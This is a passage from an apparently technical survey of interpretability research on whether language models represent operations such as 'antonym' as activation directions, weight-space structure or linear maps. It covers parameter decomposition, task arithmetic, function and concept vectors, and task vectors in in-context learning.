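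The probes seem to read a sum that the model has at least partly computed, rather than do the addition themselves, because Sun and colleagues could decode the two numbers at layer 5, long before they could decode the sum. That sum is data, and finding it does not show how the weights produced it.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

If operations lie in the weights, researchers need a way to divide the weights into meaningful parts. Neurons, attention heads and layers are poor candidates, because a computation can involve several of them and the same neuron can take part in several computations. In parameter decomposition, researchers treat all the weights as one long vector and look for simpler vectors that add up to it.

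Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may involve neurons in many layers, but it is a single vector of weights. Removing this vector should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with a trained network $f$ with weights $\theta^*$ and looks for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ with three properties:

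- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: a few components are enough for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses few directions in activation space and few layers.

In symbols, the first two are

$$\theta^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\theta^*}(x) \approx f_{\kappa(x)}(x)$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of only the components that matter most for input $x$. The method estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with the top few, and adjusts the components to reduce the difference from the original output. For simplicity, it penalises the singular values of each component's matrices, which pushes the matrices towards low rank.

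Braun and colleagues first tested this on the toy model with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, and an input uses only the columns of its active features. The method found five components that each matched one column almost exactly in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, though they were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two components because the matrix has rank two.

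The second test bears more directly on operations. A network with only 50 neurons learned to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. The method found a component for each function. Removing half of the components had little effect as long as those for the active inputs remained. When the researchers divided the neurons between two layers, the method still found components that spanned both, but more of them mixed two functions. These tests show that the method can find operations spread across neurons and layers, at least in networks built to contain separate operations.

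Attribution-based decomposition is expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq and Braun (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method that splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. Each of these has the form $uv^\top$, and applying it to an activation $h$ gives

$$(uv^\top)h = u\,(v^\top h)$$

Each part measures how far $h$ extends along $v$ and writes a multiple of $u$. A separate network learns to predict how important each part is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and the output should hardly change. A part with an importance of 0 must therefore be fully or partly removable, alongside any combination of other unimportant parts. Bushnaq and Braun report that this method recovers the known mechanisms of toy models better and avoids making the parts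 too short.

### From toy models to a small language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a revised version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their main change was to search for the multipliers that damage the output most, instead of relying only on random ones.

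The researchers divided the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. When they allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same. With two methods that decompose activations, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. The parts may therefore reflect something about the model and not just the size of the decomposition.

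The decomposition is still rough. The original model had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71. With only the parts that the method marked as important to any degree, the error was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. After 20 steps of a search for harmful multipliers, the decomposition's outputs differed moderately from the original model's, and after 160 steps they were completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness to such a search would not be desirable, but this result makes it hard to claim that the method has found all the mechanisms the model uses.

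Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One pair of parts in an attention layer makes the model attend to recent tokens. This pair has substantial weights in several heads, and removing one of the two parts greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Another pair detects "it" together with a form of "to be". As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

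These steps are narrow, so an operation such as antonym could involve many of them. Each part also belongs to a single matrix, so describing an operation that spans several layers means grouping parts from different matrices. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups parts whose importance rises and falls together across inputs, and reports success on synthetic models with known circuits. Scale remains the main obstacle. Llama 2 70B, where function vectors work well, has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of these decomposed models.

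Parameter decomposition also makes linear assumptions. It treats the weights as a sum of vectors, only a few of which matter at a time, much as the additive form of the hypothesis treats an activation. A rank-one part also reads from one direction in activation space and writes to another. Braun and colleagues point out that in the five-feature model, the components imply the directions of the features. Evidence that operations lie in rank-one parts of the weights would therefore fit well with the claim that data are directions.

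### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

Linear structure in the weights also appears without any decomposition. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. If the pretrained weights are $\theta_0$ and the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$ are $\theta_t$, the weight-space task vector is

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

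Weight-space task vectors are different from the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, which are hidden states. Adding the weight-space vectors for several image-classification tasks to one pretrained model produced a model that could do all of the tasks, usually somewhat less well than models fine-tuned separately for each task. Subtracting the vector obtained by fine-tuning GPT-2 on toxic text from the original GPT-2 made the model less toxic.

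Ilharco and colleagues also found analogies between tasks, using the king–queen calculation on entire sets of weights. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples, they took the vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added the vector for language modelling on Yelp text, and subtracted the vector for language modelling on Amazon text.

It is surprising that this works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network might compute $w_1 w_2 x$, with both weights equal to 1. If one task adds 0.1 to $w_1$ and another adds 0.1 to $w_2$, each change alone raises the output from $x$ to $1.1x$. Together they give $1.21x$, close to the $1.2x$ we would get by adding their separate effects. If each task adds 1 instead, each change alone doubles the output, but together they give $4x$, while adding their separate effects would give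 $3x$.

For small changes, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\, \theta_0 + \tau) \approx f(x;\, \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0)^\top \tau$$

The right-hand side is called the tangent-space approximation. It can still be highly nonlinear in the input $x$, but the effects of different weight changes add up exactly. A natural explanation of task arithmetic is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that this approximation holds.

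In 2023 Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard found that this explanation was insufficient. When they replaced fine-tuned image models with their tangent-space approximations, the models performed worse, so ordinary fine-tuning had moved beyond the range where the approximation is accurate. They proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement, which requires each vector to affect the output only on inputs from its own task. If $x$ belongs to task $t$, then

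$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_s \alpha_s \tau_s\Big) = f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t)$$

where the numbers $\alpha_s$ set the strength of each vector. On inputs from outside all the tasks, the output should be the same as the pretrained model's.

Linearity alone does not guarantee disentanglement. In the tangent-space approximation, the vector for another task $s$ changes the output on $x$ by $\alpha_s \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0)^\top \tau_s$, and disentanglement requires this change to be zero. Otherwise a vector for recognising digits could change the model's answers about cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that training the approximation instead of the ordinary network improved both disentanglement and task arithmetic, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on individual tasks. They found disentanglement in pretrained models but not in randomly initialised ones, so the architecture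 alone does not produce it.

### Why a direction in the weights is a different claim

The linear representation hypothesis concerns activation vectors, which vary with the text a model processes. A weight-space task vector is the same for every text, and the model does not compute it while running. Its effect on the activations, however, depends on the input. If fine-tuning changes a matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$, the matrix's output for an activation $h$ changes by $\Delta W\, h$, so a fixed vector in weight space acts on activations as a linear map.

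Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and outputs $wx$, where "hot" is again $x = +1$ and "cold" is $x = -1$. With $w = 1$ it repeats the word, and with $w = -1$ it gives the antonym, so the weight-space task vector for antonym is −2. Adding this vector changes the output by −2 for "hot" and by +2 for "cold", which no fixed displacement of the activation can do. But the edited network can no longer repeat words, whereas a tag lets one set of weights do both. Addition in weight space also does not apply one operation after another, since adding the task vector twice gives $w = -3$, while taking the antonym twice should return the original word ($w = 1$).

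Task arithmetic therefore shows that operations can have linear structure in the weights, but it is not evidence that activations represent them as directions. It may also reveal less about operations than its name suggests, because the tasks in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' account have separate sets of inputs, such as pictures of digits and pictures of cars. The antonym and synonym operations apply to the same words, so their weight-space vectors could satisfy the condition only if the rest of the prompt indicated which one to use. The activations would then have to carry that information.

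## Whether operation vectors encode the operation or its answers and wording

A function vector taken from antonym examples makes a model answer "small" after "big". It might do this by signalling later layers to produce an opposite. It might also raise the scores of common answers, or carry over patterns from the prompts it came from, such as answering with a single English word. The three views of operations differ on what such vectors should encode. If operations are directions, researchers should find one vector for "antonym" however the prompt asks for it. If operations lie only in the weights, the vectors should encode other things, such as answers, labels and wording. The linear-map view makes a weaker prediction, because a matrix describes how a model carries out an operation that something else has already selected.

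### Whether the vector contains the answers

Todd and colleagues could decode likely answers from some function vectors but not from others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extended this check to 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded into incoherent lists of words.

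A vector could also work by amplifying an answer that the model had already computed. To test this, Nadaf ran the models without examples or vectors, applied the unembedding after every layer, and checked whether the correct first token was among the top ten. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the token was in the top ten on at most 10% of prompts at every layer, yet adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of these 10, so the model did hold it in a less accessible form, but no decoder found it in the other five. In three other combinations, the unembedding could read the answer but the vector failed.

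The two measures are not quite comparable. Steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens (five for most tasks), while the decoding test covered one token at one position. Every prompt also named the task, as in "The opposite of big is", so the vector was never the only indication of what to do and may only have helped the model answer in the right form. Models that did better without a vector also did better with one, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Vectors for antonyms, plurals and the past tense lost less than 10 percentage points when Nadaf moved them between differently worded prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, but this is only modest evidence of generality because the prompts still named the task.

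Some vectors do decode into answers, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers a simple reason. In its linear model of the process, one half of the activation holds inputs and the other half holds outputs, and the task vector is a weighted sum of the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ in both halves:

$$\theta = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\; \sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)$$

The model's last step reads only the second half. With the examples France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, decoding $\theta$ would give a blend of "Paris" and "Tokyo". These answers would be left over from the examples, so finding them would not show that the vector works by promoting them.

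### Finding a negation and finding what it negates

The explanation that a vector encodes a list of answers rather than the operation is more plausible when a task has few possible answers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors and task vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences from reviews. One task was to find the negation word, which was always "not", "no" or "n't", and the other was to find the negation's scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects. For "I do not call customer service often", the model had to copy out the scope, put brackets around it in the sentence, or give its last word, "often".

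For the negation word, the best vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For the scope they reached between 0 and 50%, depending on the model and format. Both figures count only sentences that the model gets right after ten examples. It would be natural to conclude that the models have a vector for finding negations and none, or only a weak one, for finding their scope. But the accuracy with ordinary examples suggests another explanation:

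| Task | GPT-J, ten examples | Qwen3-4B, ten examples | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (the negation and everything after it) |
| Bracket the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (the same) |
| Last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (last word of the sentence) |

Always answering "not" scores slightly higher on the first task than either model does, so a vector that only promoted "not" would probably pass this test. It would fail on the scope task, where the answer changes from sentence to sentence.

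Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest instead that answers of several words are hard for a vector to trigger, or that the models do not learn scope from the examples. Answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because the vectors also did poorly on single-word answers. But the models were bad at that format even with examples, so there may have been little for a vector to capture. The study shows that a high score is little evidence that a vector encodes an operation unless we know how well a constant answer would score. It does not undermine the vectors for antonyms, because that task has as many possible answers as there are adjectives, so a constant answer would rarely be correct.

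### Examples and instructions

You can prompt a model for capitals with examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago", or with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If the model has a single vector for this operation, both prompts should produce it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from examples with those from instructions on about 50 simple tasks, mainly in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

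When a prompt gives examples, researchers hide the task by shuffling the answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with one of three things: a string of tokens to which the model assigns about equal probability, a passage of ordinary text, or an instruction for a different task. They then built each vector from the top 20 attention heads.

On prompts with neither examples nor instructions, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the example vectors did. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but not due to chance.

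Two heads can write the same direction into the residual stream, so vectors from different heads may be the same. Davidson and colleagues therefore added both vectors at once to test whether the second contributed anything. In most models, accuracy was higher than with either vector alone, but in some, adding the same vector twice helped about as much. In the network for "hot" and "cold", a tag at half strength had no useful effect, which shows how this could happen. The gain may come partly from adding a larger vector, and Davidson and colleagues do not settle how much comes from the two vectors carrying different information.

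They also mixed the two methods. They chose heads using instructions and recorded those heads' outputs on examples, then chose heads using examples and recorded their outputs on instructions. Both mixtures were less accurate than the matched vectors, but the first usually lost less accuracy. Heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples seem less useful for instructions. This seems to fit partly shared mechanisms better than a single mechanism or two unrelated ones.

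Instruction vectors from post-trained models, which have had further training to follow instructions, substantially raised accuracy in three base models without that training. Those base models must already have had weights that could respond to the vector, even though they were worse at producing an effective one from an instruction. This suggests that the vector may work as a tag, with post-training improving a signal that the base model could already act on. But the transfer had little effect in the Llama 3.2 models.

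Davidson and colleagues point out that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not prove there is none. A more direct comparison of the vectors is needed.

### The same operation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made this comparison for seven operations, including antonym, synonym, translation and plural. They wrote prompts for each operation in three formats: word lists in English, word lists in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested a small and a large version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

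Function vectors for the same operation in different formats were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different operations in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The vector for antonyms in a word list is therefore much more similar to the vector for plurals in a word list than to the vector for antonyms in a multiple-choice question.

This looks fatal to the idea of one direction per operation, but it is not. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $o$ for the operation and a part $f$ for the format, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The similarity between two formats of the same operation is then

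$$\cos = \frac{\lVert o \rVert^2}{\lVert o \rVert^2 + \lVert f \rVert^2}$$

If the format part is three times as long as the operation part, the similarity between vectors for the same operation in different formats is 1/10, close to perpendicular. The similarity between two operations in the same format is 9/10, as observed. The measurements are therefore compatible with a fixed "antonym" part much shorter than the format part, as the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis would predict. They are equally compatible with no operation part shared across formats.

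The format part of the vectors changes the effect of adding them. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three antonym pairs, followed by two translations from English to French and the word "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added the antonym vector from each format. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points. The third column is for concept vectors, an alternative they propose.

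| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word lists | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word lists | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet". The French vector therefore carried both the operation and the language. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the French translation almost as much, so the language part was not specific to French. The multiple-choice vector mainly produced the opening bracket of the answer.

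One can object that the multiple-choice prompt calls for a different operation, because it maps a word and four options to a letter. A model that has to write "(d)" needs a different signal at the last token from one that has to write "sweet". This objection weakens the multiple-choice result as evidence against operation tags, but accepting it means accepting that the vector specifies what to write next rather than the abstract relation between two opposites. The objection applies less well to the French lists, where the relation between the words is the same and only the language differs.

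### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues chose heads differently, to find a representation that does not depend on format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for each pair of prompts in a set of 1,050, then measured how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 wherever two prompts shared an operation and a 0 elsewhere. A head scores high if its output for antonyms is much the same in every format. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

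These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two sets barely overlap. The top five of each kind shared no heads in any of the four models, and the top 20 shared at most four. Concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by operation, partly because the researchers picked the heads for this property, but the steering test used separate prompts and gives independent support. As the table shows, the antonym concept vector led to "sweet" whichever format it came from. Across operations and models, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the format matched, but more consistent effects when it changed.

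However, concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the operation. Activation patching also did not identify their heads as important for performing the task, even when the researchers patched from one format to another. The "salty" prompt already contained three antonym pairs, so the vector only had to strengthen one of two competing operations. A tag in the full sense would both start the operation and stay the same across formats. Function vectors start the operation, while concept vectors come closer to staying the same across formats.

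Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept heads may detect the operation, and the function-vector heads may then turn it into instructions for the current format. Or the concept heads may be a backup the model rarely uses. The first explanation would leave the view that operations are directions almost intact, but the experiments do not show that information passes from one set of heads to the other.

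### Six ways to change a sentence

The vectors discussed so far came from short word tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues looked for operations in judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. They used 1,800 sentence pairs, 300 for each of six changes to the second sentence: negation, an antonym, a different quantifier, a more general term, a more specific term, and a different term from the same category. Their classifier used the difference $\Delta$ between the activations with the changed sentence and those with the original. It was 84.8–99% accurate in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

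High accuracy doesn't mean that each operation has its own part of the activation space. To measure this, they found the four main directions along which $\Delta$ varies for an operation, and computed its selectivity:

$$\rho_o = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert P_o\, \Delta \rVert^2 \text{ over changes of type } o}{\text{average of } \lVert P_o\, \Delta \rVert^2 \text{ over all other changes}}$$

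Here $P_o$ keeps only the part of $\Delta$ along those four directions. A selectivity of 1 means other operations change the activation along these directions just as much. The highest values for the various models and components, averaged over operations, were between 1.16 and 2.07. For negation, the average was only 1.03.

A classifier can do well even when selectivity is this low. Suppose one operation always changes two coordinates by (10, 1) and another always changes them by (10, −1). The sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly, but both changes have the same length in this plane, so the selectivity is 1. The operations in the study seem to have much in common too, with smaller differences that a classifier can use. Low selectivity is also only weak evidence against a direction for each operation, because Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the average change before finding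 the four directions. What all negations have in common could therefore lie outside the negation subspace.

Labels are the first rival explanation for the decoding. Negation, antonyms and quantifiers always produced a contradiction, while the other three changes always produced a neutral pair (neither a consequence nor a contradiction). Directions related to the label accounted for 88% of the variation in $\Delta$. But when the classifier had to choose among three operations with the same label, it was right 54% of the time for contradictions and 66% for neutral pairs, compared with 33% by guessing. Average selectivity also rose from 1.19 to 2.84 when the researchers removed the label directions. So the label cannot be the whole explanation. (It is odd that accuracy was lower with three options than with six. The two tests presumably gave the classifier different information, so their figures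 are not directly comparable.)

It is harder to rule out that the classifier detects surface words, such as "not" for negation and "no" for a quantifier. Sentence length is another possible cue, since negation raised the median from 6 tokens to 8 while antonyms left it at 5. In Qwen2.5 3B, the classifier was already 96% accurate at the second of 36 layers, where the model has had little chance to work out how two sentences are related, so its accuracy there more likely reflects the words. Aljaafari and colleagues kept the rest of each sentence as similar as possible, but this makes the changed word stand out more. Training the classifier on "did not hire" and testing it on "failed to hire" would be more informative.

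Steering tests whether the differences affect the model's output. Adding the average $\Delta$ for negation to an unchanged pair should turn the verdict from "follows" to "contradicts". This worked in 96% of cases in Phi-3, at the best layer and strength, but in only 6% in Qwen2.5 3B, where the antonym vector worked every time. In Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest selectivity, steering had almost no effect for any operation. Being able to tell operations apart in the activations therefore does not guarantee a direction that controls them.

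Even the successes could come from a vector that encodes just the label "contradiction", because the model's only output is the verdict. Such a vector taken from negation pairs should work equally well on antonym pairs. When Aljaafari and colleagues tried one operation's direction on another's pairs, it usually changed the verdict little more often than a random direction did, and directions did not reliably transfer better between operations that shared a label. This is some evidence against a pure label vector. But these results are averages over all layers and models, including Gemma, so they could hide strong effects in a few layers.

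### From the number 3 to the letter i

The best way to test whether a vector encodes an operation rather than answers or labels is to take it from one domain and use it in another. Shan does this with numbers and letters, in a single-author preprint on one model. Each domain has sixteen states in a cycle, so "next" leads from 15 to 0 and from p to a.

For the transfer from the number 3 to the letter i, the vector is the difference between two activations:

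$$\Delta(3) = h(\text{previous}, 3) - h(\text{next}, 3)$$

If the vector encodes the operation, adding it while the model works out the letter after i should move the answer from j towards h. A vector that encoded only the number answers, 2 and 4, would favour c instead, because those answers correspond to c and e.

Shan measures how far the preference moves between j and h. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model prefers h as strongly as it does when prompted for the previous letter. The score averaged 0.55 over all the states and both directions between numbers and letters. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03. The difference for a wrong pair of operations scored 0.29, so about half of the effect was not specific to the right pair.

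The wrong pair is an imperfect control. The experiment has only three operations (next, previous, and the reflection of $x$ to $15 - x$), so any wrong pair must include "next" or "previous". The difference between "reflection" and "next", for example, also removes the request for the next letter, which could by itself make j less likely. The share of the effect specific to "previous" might then be larger than one half, or much of the effect might come from cancelling the old request.

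This was the only one of 36 planned combinations to pass in two separate rounds. In the first round, the model performed the tasks reliably enough to test 12 combinations, and five passed. In the second, it did so for only six, and three passed. The reverse change, from "previous" to "next" with the same prompts, passed the first round and narrowly missed the second. Most of the 36 combinations are therefore untested rather than refuted, but one combination passing twice is weak evidence for a general claim.

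The design does help to separate a tag from a matrix. If each operation adds a fixed tag, then $\Delta(3) = v_{\text{previous}} - v_{\text{next}}$, which is the same at every state and should work at i. If each operation is a matrix applied to the vector $e(3)$ for the number, then

$$\Delta(3) = (M_{\text{previous}} - M_{\text{next}})\, e(3)$$

which is generally wrong for any other state. With sixteen states on a circle, the step from 4 to 2 points about 112° away from the step from j to h, and would push the model slightly in the wrong direction. The partial success therefore fits a tag better than a rotation. It also fits a shift along an ordering that numbers and letters share. Averaging $\Delta$ over all the states and using that one vector everywhere would test the tag more directly.

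### What each view can claim

Current evidence supports the claim that activations contain signals that select an operation and do more than list its answers. It does not yet establish that each operation has a single direction. The signal researchers can extract and use for antonyms is closer to "give the opposite, as one English word" than to the operation alone, and a model may have separate signals for the same operation when the prompt is an instruction or a multiple-choice question. The most useful next experiment would subtract the average vector for each format, then test whether the remaining "antonym" vectors are similar across formats and can still start the task on their own.

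These experiments give little support to the view that operations are linear maps. Shan's result slightly favours a tag, but the others do not test how the model turns "salty" into "sweet" once something has selected the antonym operation, so a matrix could still describe that step.

Some signals are tied to the form of the prompt, examples and instructions use separate heads, and a probe can identify some operations that steering cannot control. We would expect all of this if operations lay only in the weights. But when a model answers "sweet" because someone added a vector taken from other words, it is responding to something in its activations that represents more than those words. Defenders of the weights-only view therefore have to make the weaker claim that such signals only start the operation and that the weights contain everything about how to perform it.

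## How much of an operation a single vector can carry

If a model can already produce opposites, a vector only has to select that operation. The vector has to carry more information if the model must learn a new mapping from the prompt, or if the task has several parts. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, and a matrix that maps one such vector to another has almost 17 million, so a vector cannot simply list the entries of a matrix. If operations are directions, one vector should still be enough for any task the model can perform from examples, but if vectors only trigger operations already in the weights, one vector should fail on tasks for which the weights have no such operation.

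### One combined example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives a limit from the idea that a task vector acts as a single example, made by adding up the examples in the prompt. The derivation uses a simplified transformer without the softmax in its attention. Each prompt contains pairs $x_i$ and $y_i = W x_i$ for a new random matrix $W$, which the network has to estimate. The best single layer uses the estimate

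$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top$$

which is also the result of one step of gradient descent from zero.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. Each term $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, because all its outputs are multiples of $y_i$. Ten examples can give an estimate of rank ten. A task vector replaces the ten examples with one combined example $(\bar x, \bar y)$, so the estimate becomes $\bar y\, \bar x^\top$, which has rank one.

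Such a matrix can hardly ever swap two words, because it can do so only if their vectors are the same or opposite. Suppose it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Both vectors are then outputs of the matrix, so both are multiples of $\bar y$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is either $1$ or $-1$.

The paper tests this prediction in LLaMA 7B with tasks that run in both directions at once. For example, the prompt might show "a" becoming "A" and "B" becoming "b", so the model has to switch the case of any letter. The table compares the model's accuracy when it is given a task vector with its accuracy when it is given ten ordinary examples.

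| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The vectors did much worse than the examples on the two-way tasks. The exceptions were copying, which corresponds to $c = 1$, and antonyms, which correspond to $c = -1$ if opposites have opposite vectors. The failure on letters is the clearest, because the examples alone gave perfect accuracy there. In French, the model did poorly on the two-way task even with examples.

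But the theory also rules out operations that real models perform. If every output were a multiple of $\bar y$, one vector could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", or copy 26 different letters. LLaMA does each with one vector, so the letters must come from the weights of later layers. GPT-J's function vector for the next item in a sequence also turns "z" into "a", completing the cycle. So the rank of the mapping cannot be what limits a vector in a real model.

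A simpler cause of the failure on two-way tasks may be the dummy query at the end of the prompt from which researchers usually take a task vector. If that query determines whether the model writes a capital or a small letter, the vector carries only one of the two instructions and will be right for about half of all new letters. In LLaMA, the vectors did often produce the correct letter in the wrong case.

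As a remedy, the paper proposes inserting several vectors, one at every arrow in a prompt that also contains real examples. In LLaMA 13B, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks with four examples to 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for a single vector and 67.2% for the examples alone. With one to three examples, the gain over a single vector was between 1 and 2 percentage points. These gains are small if the problem was that one vector can stand for only one example.

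The evidence that a function vector adds up the examples is stronger than the evidence that it then acts as a single unit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that, across tasks and language models, a function vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the individual examples. The weights depend on the context, because attention shifts towards examples that are more informative and less ambiguous given the others. In a prompt containing "2: 4, 3: 9", for instance, the second pair should get more weight, since the first fits both doubling and squaring.

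### Just before the answer

Hendel and colleagues warned in 2023 that they had studied only simple tasks with one-token answers, and that harder cases might need more than one vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined when in a prompt such a vector exists and how much of a longer task it covers. They used Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts mark each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", and they copied the activation at one of these markers, or at the line break between question and answer, to the same place in a prompt without examples.

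On most of 14 simple tasks, the activation at the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task, while activations at the other markers had almost no effect. Yet once the prompt contained one complete example, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these markers. Its accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues compared only tasks with a shared vocabulary. So the model carries information about the operation through most of the prompt, but that information can start the task only when an answer is due.

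The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. An activation at "Q" might fail to restore the task because the final colon does not draw on "Q" in a prompt without examples. When Li and colleagues moved the activation from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, it restored part of the task.

On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples, up to 32, restored more accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at counting with more examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. The vector may do poorly because it overwrites what the model has already computed about the list, although function vectors, which overwrite nothing, also did poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate states,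 and that the vector either does not contain this process or cannot trigger it.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), an earlier study, reports a similar problem with sorting words into categories. No single task vector worked, and patching the activations at all the answers in the examples worked better. This also helped on a factual knowledge task, though there the information seemed to gather into a single vector in later layers. The model may therefore hold the operation in several places first and combine it only for some tasks.

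A single vector sometimes lasted through the whole of a longer answer when the task repeated one operation on several words or worked on a list as a unit. When the task combined different operations, such as an antonym followed by a translation, the vector at the colon produced only the first part. Li and colleagues found that vectors for the later parts appeared at the commas just before each part. Inserting vectors at the commas alone did not fully restore the later operations, so the task seems to be spread over the colon and the commas. The vector for "antonym" also differed slightly between the task alone and the task as the first step in a chain, though it led to the same first answer in both cases.

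These experiments insert activations at one layer and usually at one token, so a method that changes several layers might succeed where they failed. But even very simple models do not reliably form a self-contained task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors in transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks were often weak and mixed with information about the query. An additional training objective made the vectors stronger and independent of the query, which they evidently did not need to be under ordinary training.

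### Recognising a task and learning a new one

A model may recognise a task that was common in training, or it may have to work out an unfamiliar one. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied both cases in small transformers they trained themselves. In one experiment, each text is a series of rolls of a biased die. The task is the die's six probabilities, which the model must infer from the rolls.

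They define the task vector $\theta_k$ of die $k$ as the average activation after a long series from that die, minus the average over all dice. In the middle layers, the activation after $t$ rolls is then approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that point and $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one. They closely follow the probability that Bayes' rule gives to each die after the rolls so far.

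Suppose one of three equally common dice is being rolled, and they show a six with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After one six, the probabilities that each die is the one being rolled are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and after a second six they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The three task vectors sum to zero, so their sum weighted by these probabilities is zero at the start, $\tfrac14\theta_1$ after one six and $\tfrac12\theta_1$ after two. Half strength had no clear meaning for the antonym tag, but for a task vector it means that the model treats the first die as more likely than the others but not certain.

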